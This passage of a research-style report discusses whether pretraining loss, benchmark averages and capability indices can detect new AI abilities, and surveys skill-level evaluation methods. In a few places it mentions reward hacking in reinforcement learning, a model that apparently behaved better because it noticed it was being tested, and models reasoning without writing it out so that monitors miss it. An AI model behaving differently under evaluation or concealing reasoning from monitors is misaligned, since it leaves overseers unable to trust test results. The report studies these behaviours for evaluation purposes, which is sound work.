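| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The index scores seem sound because Epoch AI, which tests models independently, gives o1 almost the same score and puts o3 at 147 (90% interval 145 to 149).

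**Developers could easily make their loss look worse.** A measure often stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Developers might manage this without cheating, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Each change could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so nothing would discourage such changes. To lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which an auditor could more easily detect.

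**A limit on loss could push developers toward riskier training.** If they couldn't improve pretraining, they would probably apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways. Kaplan thinks stronger pretrained models learn good behaviour more reliably. As evidence, he published scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, in four models that went through post-training together. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

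Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is fairly weak. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't test the main worry, because it varies the strength of the pretrained model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning.

Stronger pretraining carries a risk of its own. Monitors often rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that models can do more without writing it out as their loss falls. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds other measures:

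- a capability index, measured after post-training;
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work still involves people.

Pachocki and Kaplan agree that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Loss may still indicate how capable a model could become if post-training only brings out abilities that the pretrained model already has in latent form. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge, post-training as letting the model access it, and the surrounding software as letting the model apply it. But to set a safe limit on this basis, developers would need to know the most capable model that anyone could build at a given loss. In May 2024, GPT-4o might have seemed to be that model at a loss of about 0.904. Within a year, o3 had scored 22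 points higher at nearly the same loss.

### How fast do models improve at the same loss?

Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models at a fixed loss improved by 6.9 index points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

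If the estimate applied to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over so directly. Under a cap, companies would put more effort into post-training and letting models reason for longer, and progress at a fixed loss might speed up. The estimate is also based on only 18 months of data, and it attributes all gains that don't come from lower loss to the passage of time, including any from training aimed at the benchmarks in the index.

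Critics often object that OpenAI's figures measure loss only on code, which newer models are trained on more of. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and got nearly the same result with each, so the choice of text seems to matter little for predicting an index.

Gains at a fixed loss can be much faster than Ivanov's average. Across the three Claude Sonnet models in the table, released over about eight months, the index rose by 10.5 points, a rate of nearly 16 a year, while loss stayed the same. Kaplan chose this example to make a point, so it probably isn't typical. But the wider record also suggests that reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, sped up the gains. Epoch AI found that the best index scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September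 2024, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

The relation between loss and the index has also changed over time. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. In 2026, the index has not sped up anywhere near as much as loss, for which Cotra and Denain found a factor of seven. If it had, a frontier that used to rise by 14 points a year would now be rising by about 100.

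Anthropic's latest models show both the strength and the weakness of the relation. 机器之心 gives figures for four released models and three that Anthropic has so far used only internally:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
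| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking these models by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by index score, with a rank correlation of −0.96. The only exception is the August model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score, perhaps because it had less post-training. The size of a drop in loss predicts the size of the gain in score much less well. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and the August model, the loss fell five times as much, but the index rose by only 1.2 points.

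### Which abilities arrive at which loss?

Even after correcting for post-training, developers could not tell from loss alone whether a model had a specific skill. Suppose that two developers compared their models before any post-training. The model with the lower loss would be better at predicting text, and would probably do better on an average of many tests, but it might not have learned to find flaws in software.

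Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the vertical axis of OpenAI's chart. It is hard to prove that nobody did, but the published record gives him some support. Pachocki's list matched abilities with levels of loss only after the models existed. A rise from 45% to 47% in the typical probability of the right token does not suggest that a model will start solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. The match is uncertain even in hindsight, because the models with a loss below 0.8 had been through extensive post-training, which may account for part of their skill in security and mathematics.

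The thresholds in the 2024 experiment have the same limitation. The researchers could locate the one at 2.2 only because some of their models had a loss below it. Someone who had only seen models with a higher loss would have seen the loss falling and eight kinds of test score rising, but couldn't have predicted from either that exam results were about to improve. The threshold for one set of exams also can't be used to work out the threshold for anything else.

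Models with similar losses can also differ in what they have learned. Zhao, Qin and colleagues retrained copies of one damaged model with different random seeds, and the copies reached similar losses but differed in a trivial skill. Average loss could just as easily hide a difference in a rare and important skill.

Loss can therefore be used to forecast when new abilities might appear, but not what they will be. At the recent pace, OpenAI's loss would take between two and a half and four months to fall from the November model's 0.732 to the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities. It would reach that range in roughly February or March 2027. Evaluators could plan to test more widely around that time, but they would have to decide for themselves what to look for.

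## What do benchmark averages and capability indices leave out?

Tests can show which abilities a model has, information that loss can't provide. For example, a set of mathematical problems shows directly whether a model can solve them. Developers leave out much of this detail when they report only the average score over all the questions, or an index that combines many such averages.

### A few questions in a thousand

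If 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions require a certain skill, a model that goes from getting none of them right to getting all of them right raises its score by one percentage point. But the score also depends on which questions the benchmark contains. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points, so a different set of 1,000 similar questions could easily give a score one or two points higher or lower. If evaluators tested two models on separate sets, each set would need about 16,000 questions before a one-point difference became statistically significant.

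Giving both models the same 1,000 questions makes a one-point gain easy to detect if their results differ only on the ten questions that test the new capability, because the standard error of the difference is then 0.3 points. But two releases usually differ on many questions. If the new model solves 60 that the old one missed and misses 50 that the old one solved, the net gain is still one point, but the standard error is also about one point, so the gain is hard to distinguish from noise. An evaluator who looked only at the ten relevant questions would clearly see the change.

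Other sources of noise make the average harder to interpret. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Microsoft Research, 2026) reports that a model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points between different testing programs.

A larger benchmark has a smaller sampling error, but a skill that none of its questions require still has zero weight in the average.

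### Fitting a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI fits it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Each model *m* gets a single ability, C, and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

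A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. A model with an ability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while one with an ability of 150 should score 72% and 59%.

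The fitting procedure searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the observed scores. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X was tested only on the easier one and model Y only on the harder one, and each scored 50%. Model Z was tested on both, scoring 90% on the easier and 50% on the harder. Z's scores imply that the difficulties are 22 points apart, so Y's ability must be 22 points above X's even though X and Y were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

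The formula gives each model a single ability value. If a model does much better on one benchmark than on the rest, the fit treats most of the difference as noise. For example, if a model scores 50% on each of 20 equally noisy benchmarks with slopes of 0.1, and a new skill raises one of those scores to 90%, the index goes up by roughly one point. If the skill raises one score by a single percentage point, as in the first example, the index goes up by about 0.02. Both increases are smaller than the width of the published 90% interval for OpenAI's o1, which is three points.

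Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for some fields. The mathematics and software engineering indices use benchmarks already in the general index, but the cybersecurity index adds many that are not. To assess Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, or working attacks on software flaws. A gain on a test outside the general index, however large, does not directly change that index.

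### The case for a single number

An average can still reflect a skill it doesn't include if abilities improve together, and models that do well on one kind of test do tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared scores on about 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different types.

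Researchers summarize such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. The result is often called a general factor, after a similar pattern in human intelligence tests. If *K* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component explains this share of the variance:

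(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With eight benchmarks and a correlation of 0.75, the share is 78%.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering skills such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

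The researchers also used the components to predict abilities that the eight benchmarks did not directly measure. From the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5, they could predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Several apparently sudden abilities followed smooth curves that they could predict from small models. This is good evidence that an aggregate can sometimes predict a more complex skill before it appears.

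Later studies extended the approach to far more tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. In a stricter test, they predicted the results of 27 models using only scores from models released earlier and five scores from each new model. The median error rose only to 4.8 points. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used even less information about each new model. From its answers to 16 carefully chosen questions, the method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 points.

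A few results from other benchmarks may be enough to predict roughly how a new model will do on an established one.

### What the general factor leaves over

Both methods used other models' results on a task to estimate how hard it was and how it related to other tasks, so neither could predict performance on a task that no model had attempted. A general factor can also explain most of the variance in scores and still miss an independent skill. If it explained all the variance on 99 benchmarks and none on the hundredth, it would still explain 99% overall.

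The remaining variance can also be large for a single model on a single skill. Suppose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the general factor explains 80% of their variance. The remaining 20% has a standard deviation of √0.2 × 20, or about 9 points. If this remainder follows a bell curve, about one model in twenty will score more than 18 points above or below what its general ability implies.

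Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, measured such departures for 34 models from ten companies. The models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real software problems. Either score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. DeepSeek's releases moved by 15.9 points relative to the overall trend, from unusually strong in science to unusually strong in coding. The study covers only two benchmarks and a few releases from each company, so it can't show how typical such a shift is. It does show that a company's relative strength can shift from one subject to another while the overall correlation stays high.

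Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their method's prediction error varied about 40-fold from model to model. The method became less accurate when they removed from the data any models with results similar to those of the model being predicted, and they conclude that it can't reliably predict a model with no close match. A model trained heavily in one domain may well have a set of strengths that no earlier model had, so the method is likely to be least accurate for the models most likely to have unexpected capabilities.

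Some of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 2 to 12, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds, height is a poor guide to vocabulary. Epoch AI warns that its benchmark correlations have the same weakness, since models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Someone choosing between two current models, or checking one for a dangerous skill, needs to know how skills vary among models of about the same age.

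Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that, on four common benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models appeared. If that decline is real, averages are becoming less informative about particular skills. The later group contained only four models, so the evidence is very thin, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional.

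The share also depends on which tests researchers include. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across five general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it explained about half across a more varied set of benchmarks created since 2023. *ReLE* (2026), a study of Chinese models, found an average correlation of only 0.26 between 22 areas of ability. If every pair had that correlation, the first component would explain 29% of the variance.

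Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variance in models' scores on shared benchmarks. But they could calculate this only for small groups with complete results, such as six models on 13 benchmarks. Once each benchmark's mean is subtracted, the scores of six models can vary in at most five independent directions, so any two main factors would explain much of the variance. The accuracy of their predictions is better evidence than this percentage.

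Safety tests seem to have less in common than tests of general ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a third, which penalizes models for refusing harmless ones. Averaging the three scores would therefore partly hide a change in how readily a model refuses. A truthfulness test and another safety test formed a factor almost unrelated to refusal.

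*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for models' abilities, using answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. The chosen structure gives each model a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general ability alone. The general ability therefore provides most of the predictive power, but it misses some systematic differences between models. Even the chosen structure left some correlations between individual questions unexplained, which suggests that those questions shared skills that neither the general ability nor the benchmark-specific ones captured.

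### Why do the scores rise together?

Whether the general factor will remain a good guide depends on what causes it. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them to meet customer demand for versatile models. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

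In a deep world, an untested skill would probably improve along with the general factor. In a contingent world, it might not improve at all until a developer worked on it, and it could then improve a lot while other skills stayed the same.

Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it. These models were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matched Anthropic's priorities at the time. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI considers developers' heavy investment in specialized training data to be stronger evidence. Neither observation rules out that training in one area also helps in others. Most likely, models have a large shared ability, but a developer can still push particular skills well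 above it.

New kinds of tests can help show how far the shared ability extends. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain any. On a hard version with images, several models scored close to zero despite having a full record of their earlier moves. Eleven people, who had to rely on memory, averaged 0.88 out of 1.

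The new tests still correlated with the standard ones, and the best models matched or beat people when the tests used text instead of images. The general factor was therefore somewhat informative about the new tasks, but nobody could have predicted from it that a generally strong model might fail a simple visual search. A model could also be unexpectedly good at something nobody had tested.

### Which skills do existing tests cover?

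Researchers have begun to examine the contents of benchmarks to find skills that receive little or no weight. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) did this using a model's own internal concepts, which they identified with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable concept. Software then labels each component.

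The researchers ran the questions from ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and recorded how active each concept was. A concept's coverage on a benchmark is its total activity, adjusted for question length, divided by that of the average concept, so a value of 1 means average coverage. They then averaged each concept's coverage across the benchmarks.

Most concepts had little coverage, while a few had a great deal. Discussion of English Premier League football, especially teams from Manchester, was one of the ten best-covered concepts. The idea that an assistant should keep professional boundaries when asked to role-play was among the least covered. The researchers found that 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing altogether, including some related to law and to how an AI system discusses itself.

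The 1% figure probably understates the gaps in skills. A question can activate a concept just by mentioning it, even if answering requires no skill in that area. For instance, a question about a hospital's computer network could activate concepts related to security without testing whether the model can attack or defend anything. The method also finds gaps only for concepts that the autoencoder has learned, so it could miss a skill that the model lacks or one that combines several familiar concepts.

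*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds benchmark questions relevant to a particular use. A person describes the use, such as "programming in Python", and a language model writes sample test questions for it. The program then searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions with a similar meaning, and another language model removes those that are clearly irrelevant. When the researchers changed "Python" to "Go", another programming language, the program found far fewer questions. A high score for programming may therefore mostly reflect skill in Python.

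They also found that tests of the same subject can disagree. Some of the models that ranked highest on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge ranked near the bottom when they had to complete passages on the subject. Results may therefore depend on the format of the questions, so including a topic in a benchmark is not enough to measure what models know about it.

BenchBrowser can't prove that a skill is untested, because its search may miss relevant questions. In automatic checks, 89% of the top 20 results were relevant for broad topics, but only 56% were relevant for specific applications, such as preparing for a particular exam. The researchers suspect that benchmarks contain few questions about such uses, which would itself be a gap in coverage.

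There is also no complete list of skills to check benchmarks against. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no classification of AI capabilities is widely accepted. It adds that results depend heavily on the chosen examples and prompts, which makes it hard to show with confidence that a system can't do something dangerous.

A good average can hide many gaps in a model's rare knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on facts and practices that seldom appear in training text. It groups them into four overlapping kinds: uncommon languages and dialects, less documented cultures, specialist fields, and events that are very recent or poorly recorded. For example, models may do well on bar exams but invent answers about local laws and the procedures of lower courts. In one medical study discussed in the review,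 open-source models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms.

These are hidden weaknesses, not hidden abilities, but an average conceals both in the same way.

An earlier case comes from medical imaging, where the hidden group was included in the test and wasn't very small. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described hidden stratification, in which a category contains unlabelled subgroups on which a program performs very differently. In one example, a program that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking an image of a collapsed lung above one without. But most of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for those patients and 0.77 for the rest.

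The program did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because doctors had already found and treated the others. The original labels did not record who had a drain, so nobody could calculate separate figures for the two groups until a radiologist went back through the images and marked the drains.

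## How can skills be tracked one by one?

The radiologist's marks on the X-rays made it possible to score each group of patients separately. Evaluators can do the same for language models by labelling each test question with the skills it needs and reporting a score for each skill, which together form a skill profile. Language models can now label tens of thousands of questions, so a profile covering hundreds of skills is easy to produce. Making it reliable is harder, because each skill is tested by only a few of the questions, so some scores will change by chance.

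### Regrouping questions by skill

Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, sorted about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks into "skill slices". A slice is a set of questions, often from several benchmarks, that need the same skill. Most of the benchmarks combined text with images. The researchers built the slices in three steps:

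1. GPT-4o solved each question step by step and named the skill used in each step. It gave several names, from broad ("perception") to narrow ("treble clef recognition").
2. A program grouped the questions that shared a name. There were about 128,000 different names.
3. The researchers kept the 278 slices with at least 100 questions and calculated each model's accuracy on them.

The researchers started from written solutions because a question's wording often doesn't reveal which skills it needs. To check the labels, they asked three models to pick out the relevant skills from a list that also contained randomly chosen ones. The models accepted 94% of GPT-4o's labels, and the rate was about the same for questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly. This suggests most labels are relevant, but the check can't show whether GPT-4o left any skills out.

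GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other. But Gemini was 18 points better than the average of the other two at computing molar mass, and 19 points worse at applying constitutional law.

Luck may have contributed to these gaps because they are among the largest across hundreds of slices. If the models were equally good at everything and answered independently with 50% accuracy, the largest gap would typically be about 18 points with 100 questions in every slice. The real noise was probably smaller, because some slices were larger and models tend to miss the same questions. Moayeri and colleagues found that the differences carried over to other questions. When they sent each question to the model that did best on other questions requiring the same skills, overall accuracy rose by about 3 points.

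A low score on a slice may come from a different skill that the same questions require. To check for this, the researchers turned single steps of the solutions into questions, such as "What are the notes?" for reading music, and asked the models each one five times. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills with low slice accuracy (correlation −0.68), so slice accuracy reflected the skills themselves to some extent.

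### Searching a tree of abilities

A broad label such as "algebra" can hide a failure at abstract algebra, while a very narrow one may cover only two or three questions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, avoid choosing one level of detail by arranging a benchmark's questions in a tree:

1. A language model describes the ability that each question tests.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar descriptions.
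3. A clustering algorithm uses these numbers to divide the questions into groups, and keeps dividing the groups until each branch ends in a single question.
4. A language model names each group by summarizing the descriptions below it.

A program then searches the tree from the top for groups on which a model scores significantly below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 40% of a group's questions right. If the group has ten questions, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score this low or lower about 17% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. With 40 questions, the chance is under 1%. The program reports the group as a weakness if all of its sufficiently large subgroups also score significantly below the threshold. Otherwise, it searches further down the tree.

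On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes. Zeng and colleagues also tested their method on simulated results with ten known weaknesses, and it generally recovered the weaknesses better than two earlier methods did. When they trained a small model on examples aimed at the weaknesses they had found, its accuracy on MATH improved 2.5 times as much as when they used general mathematics examples.

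The same search can look for unusual strengths, which matter more for detecting a new critical capability. It can also expose faults in a test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group of requests labelled as ethical and inclusive communication. Many of those requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied.

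### Rating what each question demands

Accuracy on a slice depends on how hard its questions are, so a model that scores 70% on logic and 50% on law isn't necessarily better at logic. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates every question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each runs from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

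GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written instructions with examples for each level. On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the agreed ratings of five people. To find a model's level on one scale, the researchers select the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than that one, plot the model's success rate against that demand, and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's level is the demand at which the curve shows a 50% success rate.

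Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has a level of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the selected questions right. If the test contained hundreds of extra copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its level would still be 4.3. The level also stays the same when researchers test other models, unlike an index fitted to many models at once.

The ratings can also predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models and measured its AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing. The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Predictors given the full text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model responds.

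These scales help predict performance on unfamiliar questions, but they are too broad to detect every critical capability. A model could learn to find software flaws with its level on the formal sciences scale barely changing, because that scale also covers mathematics, logic and statistics.

### How many questions does each skill need?

If a model answers half of a skill's 20 test questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 28% to 72%. If two such models are tested on separate sets of 20 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 16 points. Halving either error requires four times as many questions.

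Existing benchmarks often have too few questions per skill to track skills one by one. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and estimated each one for 41 models. The estimates became unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions, and only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten in each of the three benchmarks. For 14 of those 19, the estimates from any two benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5.

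*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups the skills needed to answer 9,523 questions from five benchmarks into 100 clusters. Each skill had about 139 questions on average, but 36% of the skills had fewer than ten.

### Borrowing information from related skills

Evaluators can reduce the error by pooling, which means combining a skill's own score with results on related skills. Suppose that true accuracies within a group of skills have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 questions per skill, the best simple estimate gives 44% of the weight to the skill's own score and 56% to the group's mean:

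weight on own score = 10² / (10² + 11.2²) = 0.44

Pooling results across skills lowers the typical error from 11 points to 7.5, but it also makes an isolated gain harder to see. If a model scores 80% on one skill and about 50% on the others, the pooled estimate for the stronger skill is only 63%.

Arda and colleagues use a more elaborate form of pooling to profile new models. They first estimated skill levels for 3,048 existing models and calculated which skills were correlated. A new model starts with the average profile. Each answer changes the estimates for the skills that the question tests and for any correlated skills. To learn more from each question, the program prioritises questions that test several skills and that the model has about an even chance of getting right.

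After 20 such questions, the predicted benchmark scores were off by 6.1 points on average, about the same as after 100 random questions. Predictions from the average profile, which used no answers from the new model, were off by only 9.5 points.

The method needed more questions to estimate the skill profile itself. After 100 chosen questions, the estimated skill levels had an average correlation of 0.53 with estimates based on all 7,618 available answers. Using all those answers instead of none raised the average AUC for predicting a model's individual answers from only 0.68 to 0.69. Most of the method's ability to predict single answers therefore came from how hard each question was for all models, and little came from the particular model's estimated strengths.

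*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a way to estimate a model's abilities without testing each one. A language model divides a field into abilities. A program then tests the most informative ones and predicts the rest from the results for abilities with similar descriptions. This takes many fewer test questions, but it would miss a jump in one untested ability if similar abilities stayed the same.

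### False alarms

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 500 skills and raises an alarm whenever a difference would have less than a 5% chance of arising by luck. Even if the models' skills don't differ, the evaluator will raise about 500 × 0.05 = 25 alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. The limit for each skill becomes 0.01%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. This stricter limit makes real gains harder to detect. The third and fourth columns of the table give the gain that an evaluator would detect four times out of five, assuming that accuracy rises from below 50% to equally far above it and that the two models' answers are independent.

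| Questions per skill | Standard error of one score | Detectable gain, one skill tested | Detectable gain, corrected for 500 skills | Questions needed for 500 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 43 points | 71 points | 10,000 |
| 100 | 5 points | 20 points | 33 points | 50,000 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 9 points | 15 points | 250,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 4 points | 7 points | 1,000,000 |

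(The last column assumes that each question tests one skill. Questions that test several skills would reduce the total.)

Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the noise, but the corrected limit is still strict. Suppose the old model fails all 20 questions on a skill and the new one gets 14 right. The standard test for paired answers gives a probability of 2 × 0.5¹⁴, or 0.012%, that all 14 changes would go the same way by luck, which just misses the limit. If the questions were impossible to guess, an evaluator should ignore the test and take the 14 successes seriously.

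The correction makes a large difference. When Arda and colleagues compared 81 models before and after training to follow instructions, the average estimated level changed by more than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 74 of the 100 skills. Only 14 changes remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Some of the others may well be real but too small to detect with 81 pairs. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of groups they test, but leave users to choose a stricter threshold.

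A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The evaluator usually ranks the results by how likely chance alone is to produce them, starting with the least likely, and compares the *k*-th probability with a limit of 5% × *k*/500. If 30 skills have clearly improved, the limit for the 30th is 0.3%, much easier to meet than 0.01%. About one alarm in twenty may then be false. But if a critical skill is the only one to improve, its limit is still 0.01%, so this method doesn't help.

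Evaluators can also test in two rounds. If they retest the 25 false alarms with 100 new questions each, only one or two should be flagged again. This takes 2,500 extra questions, far fewer than testing every skill with 100 would take, but a real gain now has to pass both tests.

Naming the most important skills in advance also helps. With 10,000 questions, an evaluator could give 500 to each of ten critical skills and still have about ten for each of the other 490. After correcting for ten tests instead of 500, the evaluator could detect a gain of about 12 points in a critical skill. However, the evaluator must already know which skills are critical.

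### Searching for abilities that nobody listed

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one language model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". In each round, the scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the task for errors and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't "interestingly new". If it keeps the task, the subject attempts it several times. The program records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

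With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each. People judged 92% of the tasks to be clear and valid. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

Automatic scoring mostly agreed with human judgement, but it was slightly too generous and least reliable on the hardest tasks. The lower reliability is a serious weakness for finding critical capabilities, because a new one is likely to appear first on hard tasks. The tasks were also short text exchanges, so they could not reveal abilities that take many steps or need tools.

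About a fifth of the proposed tasks still passed the test for novelty after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from complete. When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, it produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, including more abstract and interdisciplinary ones that GPT-4o had not proposed. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since each scientist judged the novelty of its own tasks. But the difference in subject matter suggests that using several scientists would broaden the search.

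*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) continues this line of work. Its program prompts a model to create either a completely different kind of task or a harder version of an earlier one, depending partly on how hard the earlier task was.

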